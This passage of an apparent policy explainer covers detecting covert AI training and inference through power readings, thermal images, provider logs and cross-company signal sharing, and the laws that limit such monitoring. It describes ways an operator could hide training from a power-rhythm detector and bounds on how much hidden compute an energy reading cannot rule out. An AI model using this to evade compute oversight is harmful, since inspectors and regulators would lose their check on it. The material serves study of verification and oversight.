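The tracker detected all the simulated training runs, both when their rhythm was steady and when it drifted by a typical 0.4 cycles a second. A simpler test for a single fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but 23% when it drifted. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate using simulated sites that ran mostly inference, along with some small training jobs.

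The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%, and averaging over a full second reduced it to 32%. A smart meter that reports every 15 minutes is 1,800 times too slow, so an inspector would need to install a faster one. Some fast meters filter out rapid changes before recording, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that such a meter would need to take about 3.4 readings a second.

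A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one day-long test, which raised a false alarm at 3 of 2,000 simulated honest sites. They also studied eight methods an operator might use to hide training, and only one evaded the tracker in more than a quarter of the windows. The strongest form of that method escaped detection in 73% of windows, but the day-long test still caught 87% of the runs that used it. In a small experiment with real training, this form required 93% more computing to train a model equally well.

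All of the detection rates come from simulated power. The model of training's power use is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the model for inference themselves and have not compared it with readings from a real site. They took real measurements only on single A100s, and only of the overhead of hiding and how one GPU's power varies. Batteries that smooth a site's load could also remove the rhythm, and the meter would then have to be between the batteries and the GPUs.

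The detector can't confirm inference because it treats inference as the background. A result of "no training" would fit a site that was running inference, rendering films or nearly idle. Inference can also be mistaken for training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers processing a large prepared batch, or running only prefill under constant demand, may have a regular power cycle like that of training.

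### How much computing could a power reading miss?

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues ask how much computing an operator could have done beyond the work it declared, given an inspector's measurement of the total energy used. They assume that the declared work took place and that the meter is accurate.

The answer depends on the energy needed for each arithmetic operation, which is far from constant. On an A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of the numerical precision. Even at 16-bit precision, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19, mostly because of the numbers in the calculation. An inspector has to accept any total that expensive but honest work could explain. If the declared work was actually cheap, the unexplained energy could have gone to hidden work:

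hidden operations ≤ (range of declared cost × declared operations + uncertainty in other power use) / lowest cost of a hidden operation.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the declared work uses 42% of that capacity, the 1.09-picojoule range in its energy per operation leaves about 143 watts unexplained. Uncertainty about the card's other power use adds 41 watts, for a total of 184. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the A100's 16-bit capacity. The ratio can exceed 1 because the A100 does simpler 8-bit operations up to twice as fast.

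In theory, this is the largest amount the inspector can't rule out, but an operator may not be able to achieve it. In tests on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues created pairs of runs that used the same total energy, even though one run in each pair included hidden operations equal to as much as 41% of the machine's capacity.

Additional knowledge reduces the limit. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

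| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work that power can't exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared numerical precision | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again, and the GPU's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two tested language-model calculations | 0.071 |
| The GPU was not cold and unused at any point | 0.059 |

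A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the example agent's 42 million tokens a day on a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 10% of an A100's 16-bit capacity. By this count, an inspector with the knowledge in the second row could rule out the agent only if they could also justify the assumption in the third row. The count leaves out the time and energy that decode spends moving data, and including them would make the agent harder to hide.

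The lower limits may be out of reach in practice. Kimpson and colleagues say that inspectors currently have no reliable way to observe the clock speed of a GPU the operator controls, and without the clock speed the limit stays at about 1. They measured energy with the A100's own counter, not an external meter. A site meter would also include cooling and power supply losses, which add uncertainty. They have not extended the calculation to many machines.

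### A cryptocurrency mine mistaken for a cannabis farm

Cryptocurrency mining computers, like a busy model server, can run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In May 2021, police in England raided an industrial unit in Sandwell expecting to find cannabis, but found about 100 computers apparently mining Bitcoin, according to The Independent's *Police looking for cannabis farm find illegal crypto ‘mine’ instead*. Fortune's *British cops thought they were busting a pot farm* (2021) reports that a police drone had detected heat from the unit, and that accounts of similar mistakes go back a decade.

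After the raid, the electricity company confirmed that someone had bypassed the supply to steal power. The Independent says intelligence about a suspected cannabis farm had led the police to the site. The case therefore shows how easily investigators can misread a large, hot load, but it isn't an example of finding a mine through electricity records.

The same signs can lead police to a real cannabis farm. Greater Manchester Police's *Cannabis farm worth more than £2 million seized by officers in Tameside* (2025) describes a December raid that also followed thermal images from a drone. Officers found thousands of plants and another bypassed electricity supply. The Sandwell officers' guess was still reasonable, since a sergeant said she believed the Sandwell mine was only the second her force had found.

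Utilities search electricity records for theft. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines two methods and tests them on Irish smart meter data. One looks for customers whose recorded use is linked to unexplained losses on the network, and the other looks for unusual patterns among thousands of customers. Neither is designed to identify the equipment using the electricity.

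These methods would be much less useful for finding self-hosted AI. An operator who pays for all the electricity causes no unexplained loss, so only an unusual pattern of use could attract attention. If the operator bypasses the meter, the records will show too little use, so a search for unusually large customers would miss the site, although a search for losses might find it.

### Heat, cooling and satellite images

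Thermal images rarely show what kind of computing a site is doing, because a watt of electricity produces the same heat whether a GPU is training a model, answering questions or mining Bitcoin. As the Sandwell case shows, they may not even distinguish computers from plant lamps.

Cooling equipment is better evidence of a site's size than of what its computers are doing. Vercellino and colleagues list chillers, cooling towers, transformers and backup generators among the usual equipment of a large data centre. Where these are outdoors, a satellite image might show them and allow a rough estimate of the site's capacity, which an inspector could use to decide where to put a meter. But the equipment would look much the same at a data centre that stored files or ran ordinary websites. Repeated thermal images would not reveal the rhythm of training either, because buildings and cooling water change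 temperature far more slowly than once a second.

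## Who may collect and share this evidence?

Laws and contracts limit what an observer may do with a trace, even when the equipment can record it. A provider may keep a customer's prompts for as long as their contract allows. American police generally need a warrant to measure the heat coming from someone's home.

### What providers keep and read

OpenAI keeps most API customers' prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same normal limit. But if Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven. Anthropic could therefore have the scores for five years after deleting the text needed to check them.

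A provider that keeps prompts for thirty days would still have those from a three-week theft like METR's if the victim noticed soon afterwards. After a longer delay, the provider would probably have deleted them.

The two companies now treat customers with zero-retention contracts differently. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists them, and in November they included Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and they can't alter the log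 of their access.

The requirement also applies when customers reach these models through another company's cloud. On Bedrock, customers must choose a setting that permits AWS to retain their data and share it with the model's developer. But Anthropic says the retained data stays in AWS, so it is unclear how much of the text Anthropic can obtain.

OpenAI still offers zero retention for its frontier models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system then in testing that looks for misuse across related requests. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the text, for instance to appeal a suspension.

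In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar arrangement, except that the customer's own staff receive and review the alerts. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use some of the listed models with zero retention.

Alerting the customer makes sense when someone has stolen the customer's key, but if the customer is the abuser, the alert warns them that someone has noticed. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to customers on the temporary arrangement, so Anthropic would not depend entirely on their honesty. OpenAI's staff would receive a signal about an abusive customer but would have to decide what to do without reading the conversation. That could lead to more mistaken suspensions, because human review, as Anthropic acknowledges, helps clear false alarms.

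### When providers tell the authorities

OpenAI (2025) gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic has a similar policy. It usually notifies the user, and generally tells agencies that want a business customer's data to ask that business first. Both companies publish counts of government requests, and those for July to December 2025 are below.

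| Type of request | OpenAI: received | OpenAI: led to disclosure | Anthropic: received | Anthropic: led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and other non-content data | 224 | 146 | 20 | 7 |
| Prompts, answers and other content | 75 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are tiny compared with the companies' customer bases, but they don't include every national-security demand. Anthropic reports those separately, after a year's delay and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

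Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data. Under US law, an agency can ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant or other order. Such a request can save records that the provider would normally delete after 30 days, but not text that it never kept.

A provider can also contact the police on its own initiative. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister that it had banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral to the police. In February 2026, the account's owner allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have referred the account under the protocol it has since adopted.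 A lower threshold might prevent some attacks, but providers would also report more innocent people to the police, such as novelists writing violent scenes.

Private parties can seek records too. OpenAI (2026) accepts valid subpoenas in civil cases and notifies users before disclosure where the law allows. A company whose API key was stolen could try to identify the thief this way, although the records might lead only to a reseller.

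### What may an employer monitor?

An employer often has its own copy of what staff ask an AI service. OpenAI lets enterprise customers download logs from a compliance platform, which keeps them for 30 days, but the employer can store its copies for longer. Whether the employer may read them depends on where the staff work.

In Europe, the leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A Romanian company recorded an engineer's messages on a work account for about a week, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. It said they should have asked whether the company had warned him in advance, how far the monitoring went, what justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. It also said that reading the content of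 messages needs a stronger justification than monitoring their flow. By that reasoning, a European employer could more easily defend counting connections to AI providers than reading prompts.

Since May 2022, private employers in New York that monitor employees' email, phone or internet use have had to give new staff written notice, obtain an acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. They don't have to show that the monitoring is necessary. The law exempts systems that manage the type or volume of internet traffic solely to maintain or protect a computer system, provided they don't target an individual. This exemption might cover a company-wide search for malware that calls AI providers, but it would not cover reading one employee's prompts.

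### Do cloud hosts have to identify their customers?

Cloud hosts know which account rented a GPU, but the name on the account may be false. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to propose rules for checking foreign customers' identities. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also called for hosts to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both. It would have required hosts to collect a customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. Hosts would have had to check every customer to some extent, since they can't otherwise know who is foreign.

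The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order but left his own in force. No final rule appears to have followed, so federal law still seems to let most American hosts decide how thoroughly to identify ordinary customers.

Even the full proposal would have missed much of what matters to someone investigating inference. The reports covered training, so the agent that makes 2,000 requests a day would not have triggered one. The identity checks would have applied to the agent's operator if they rented a machine. But the checks would have helped little against an intruder who starts machines in someone else's account, because the host would have verified the account's owner.

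### Heat and electricity at home

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Two cases apply it to measurements like those that could reveal a computer running in a home.

In **Kyllo v. United States** (2001), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that scanning a home with a thermal imager was a search. Under the ruling, the government presumptively needs a warrant when it uses a device that is "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going inside. In January 1992, a federal agent who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis had scanned his Oregon home from a car on the street. The roof over the garage and one wall were hotter than the rest of the house. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and electricity bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.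 The dissenters argued that the imager had measured only heat that had already left the house.

The ruling restricts the government, so it doesn't stop a neighbour or a researcher from using a thermal camera. It also protects homes more clearly than businesses. In 1986 the Supreme Court had allowed officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, and *Kyllo* left that decision in place. A thermal survey of a data centre would be easier to defend than one of a home. The protection for homes may weaken, because cheap thermal cameras that attach to phones are now on sale and a future court might decide that they are in general public use.

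**Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville (2018)** concerned a city-owned electricity utility in Illinois that installed smart meters, recorded residents' use every 15 minutes and kept the readings for up to three years. A residents' group sued. The federal appeals court for the region held that collecting the readings was a search, because they can reveal when people are home and which appliances they use. But the court found the search reasonable without a warrant because the city collected the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone, and its policy was to give the police readings only with a warrant or court order.

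The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. A utility that searched its records for suspected AI servers on behalf of the police would be much closer to the situation they warned about. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It concerns a city-owned utility, and a private company's records raise different questions.

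More frequent meter readings would be more useful to an investigator but also more intrusive. Kimpson and colleagues' method for detecting AI training needs at least two readings a second. They designed it for data centres, where an operator could agree to such a meter as part of an inspection, but it would be hard to justify installing one in every home.

### What does each kind of evidence cost in privacy?

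| Evidence | What it can help prove | What else it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment records | Who pays for an account, and which accounts are linked | Names, addresses and finances |
| Request times and token counts | That inference took place, and how much | Working hours and the size of a project |
| Prompts and answers | Often the purpose of the inference | Health, legal advice, trade secrets and private thoughts |
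| Network connections | That a machine contacted an AI service | Other services that people use |
| A copy of a disk | That the machine held a model and perhaps ran it | Everything else on the disk |
| GPU load and power | The probable type of computing | Usually little about the content |
| Smart-meter readings | A large, steady load | When people are at home |
| Thermal images of a home | Unusual heat | Activity in particular rooms |

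More intrusive evidence isn't always more informative. Token counts measure the amount of inference better than a copy of a disk does, and they expose far less private information. A thermal image of a home reveals something about the people inside but can't distinguish a GPU from a plant lamp. The trade-off is hardest when an investigator needs to know what the inference was for, because prompts often show this and counts and power readings can't. The investigator can limit the harm by starting with counts and reading the text only to answer a specific question that arises from them. This approach would miss abuse at normal-looking volumes, which is the main argument for letting software scan the text of every request.

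### When each company sees only a part

Suppose the example agent's operator sends 1,000 requests a day to one provider and 1,000 to another, and runs the agent program on a rented cloud machine. Each provider sees half the requests, and the cloud host sees a machine with encrypted connections. All three may have too little evidence to act.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose two remedies in their May 2026 report for IAPS. One is a common standard for public alerts about malicious agents. They find that current alerts often leave out the model's version, describe attack methods inconsistently and appear long after the events. In its report on GTG-1002, for example, Anthropic said that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work but did not explain how it measured that share.

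Under the standard, an alert would name the exact model, describe the software that directed it and be machine-readable. It would prioritize evidence that is hard for an attacker to change. An agent can switch internet addresses in seconds, but it may have fewer hacking tools to choose from, and it can't skip some steps and still reach its goal. Industry groups would write the first version, and established standards bodies could take over later.

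Attackers can read public alerts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that agents may adapt and want the rules on timing to allow for this. Alerts would also describe how attackers got around a model's safeguards, which could help imitators. It might be safer to send those details only to other providers.

The second proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), in which AI providers and cloud hosts around the world would pool signals about malicious agents. The exchange would analyse these signals, warn those affected and eventually coordinate action. Members might install sensors in the gateways that receive API requests, or run a shared network of decoy servers. In the example, the exchange might notice that the same payment card paid for both provider accounts and the rented machine. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker running an open-weight model independently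 would still be hard to detect.

### Objections to an exchange

**Privacy.** The shared data could include conversations and models' reasoning, and a single break-in at the exchange could expose many companies' customers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend research into how little data would be enough, along with methods for analysing data without pooling it. They also point to CRISP, a programme in which devices at North American electricity companies automatically send network data to a central team. It covers about 70% of the market, which shows that automatic sharing can work on a large scale. CRISP is only a partial precedent, though, because the electricity companies share data about their own networks, while an AI provider would be sharing data about customers who might not have agreed to it.

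AI providers compete with each other, and sharing usage data could reveal their biggest customers or how fast a product is growing. A joint decision to refuse a customer might also break antitrust law. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some antitrust and other claims when they share technical signs of a cyber threat. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider legal certainty essential and want governments to examine whether companies need more protection. Even with that protection, companies might be reluctant to share because it takes work and puts their reputations at risk.

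If companies share evidence, one company's mistake could lead all of them to block an innocent customer. Attackers might also cause such mistakes on purpose. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case in which attackers fed the domain names of legitimate security companies to researchers' decoys, and other defenders then blocked those companies. Limiting sharing to a smaller, trusted group could improve the data, but it would also leave out some companies that see part of an attack.

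How sharing affects errors depends on what members do with a signal. Suppose five providers share a million innocent customers, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If all five ban anyone that one of them flags, about 5,000 customers lose access to all five. If they require flags from at least two providers, and the mistakes are independent, about ten do. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because an honest security-testing company might look suspicious to all five. An exchange would be safer if members treated its signals as a reason to check their own records, and if a customer who won an appeal with one member could have the correction sent to the others.

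### What exists already

Several organisations do part of this work, but none appears to combine usage signals from AI providers and cloud hosts on the scale that IAPS proposes.

- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, is the nearest equivalent. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that its membership rules exclude cloud platforms and that it divides its attention among several risks. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the forum and run the largest Western clouds. Smaller hosts and foreign developers are outside it.
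- The Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024, shares signs of fraud among companies and has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million. About 60% of the signals were new to the organisations that received them. It shows that large rivals will cooperate, though a fraudulent web address is much less sensitive than a customer's prompts.
- FS-ISAC shares threat information among financial institutions in more than 70 countries. It could pass on warnings about malicious agents, but its members are mostly potential victims and don't see inside the AI services that attackers use.

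Companies also share evidence case by case, as Anthropic did after the GTG-1002 campaign. This exposes customers' data less routinely than an exchange would. But someone has to suspect a connection first, and in the Hugging Face case that took about a week.

### Sharing matches and counts instead of text

Companies can sometimes compare evidence without showing it to each other, most simply by exchanging hashes. AI companies already use this method against child sexual abuse material by comparing uploaded files with a list of hashes of known images. Anthropic used hash matching and classifiers to find such material and reported 5,005 items to the US clearinghouse for these cases in the second half of 2025.

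Hashes would also match if an attacker sent the same block of instructions to two providers, but changing one word would break the match. The hacking tool in Sysdig's June case sent the same block with every request to one server. Hashes are unsafe for short, predictable data such as telephone numbers, because the recipient can hash every possible number and look for a match. A method called private set intersection avoids this. Two companies run a joint encrypted calculation, and each can learn which payment cards appear in both customer lists without learning the rest of the other's list.

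Once companies have found a match, they can add up their counts privately. Suppose three providers discover that the same card pays for accounts with all of them, and those accounts make 700, 900 and 400 requests a day. They could proceed as follows:

1. The first provider adds a secret random number, say 5,318, to its 700 and passes on 6,018.
2. The second adds 900 and passes on 6,918.
3. The third adds 400 and returns 7,318.
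4. The first subtracts 5,318 and announces the total, 2,000.

All three providers now know that together they are serving the example agent's entire workload, and none has revealed its own count. The method assumes that everyone reports honestly and that no two providers share information. With only three participants, any two could subtract their own counts from the total and learn the third's. In a larger group, stronger versions of the method can keep a provider's count secret even if some of the others work together, but they require more computation.

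American law may also make counts easier to share than text. The Stored Communications Act generally bars the services it covers from voluntarily giving other companies the content of customers' messages, but it lets them share other records more freely. It is less certain how far the Act applies to conversations with an AI model.

A shared total still doesn't show whether the operator is attacking a network or comparing three models for a legitimate product. To find out, one of the providers would have to read some of the prompts or ask the customer. If all three providers had zero-retention contracts with the customer, the customer might be the only one who still has the text.
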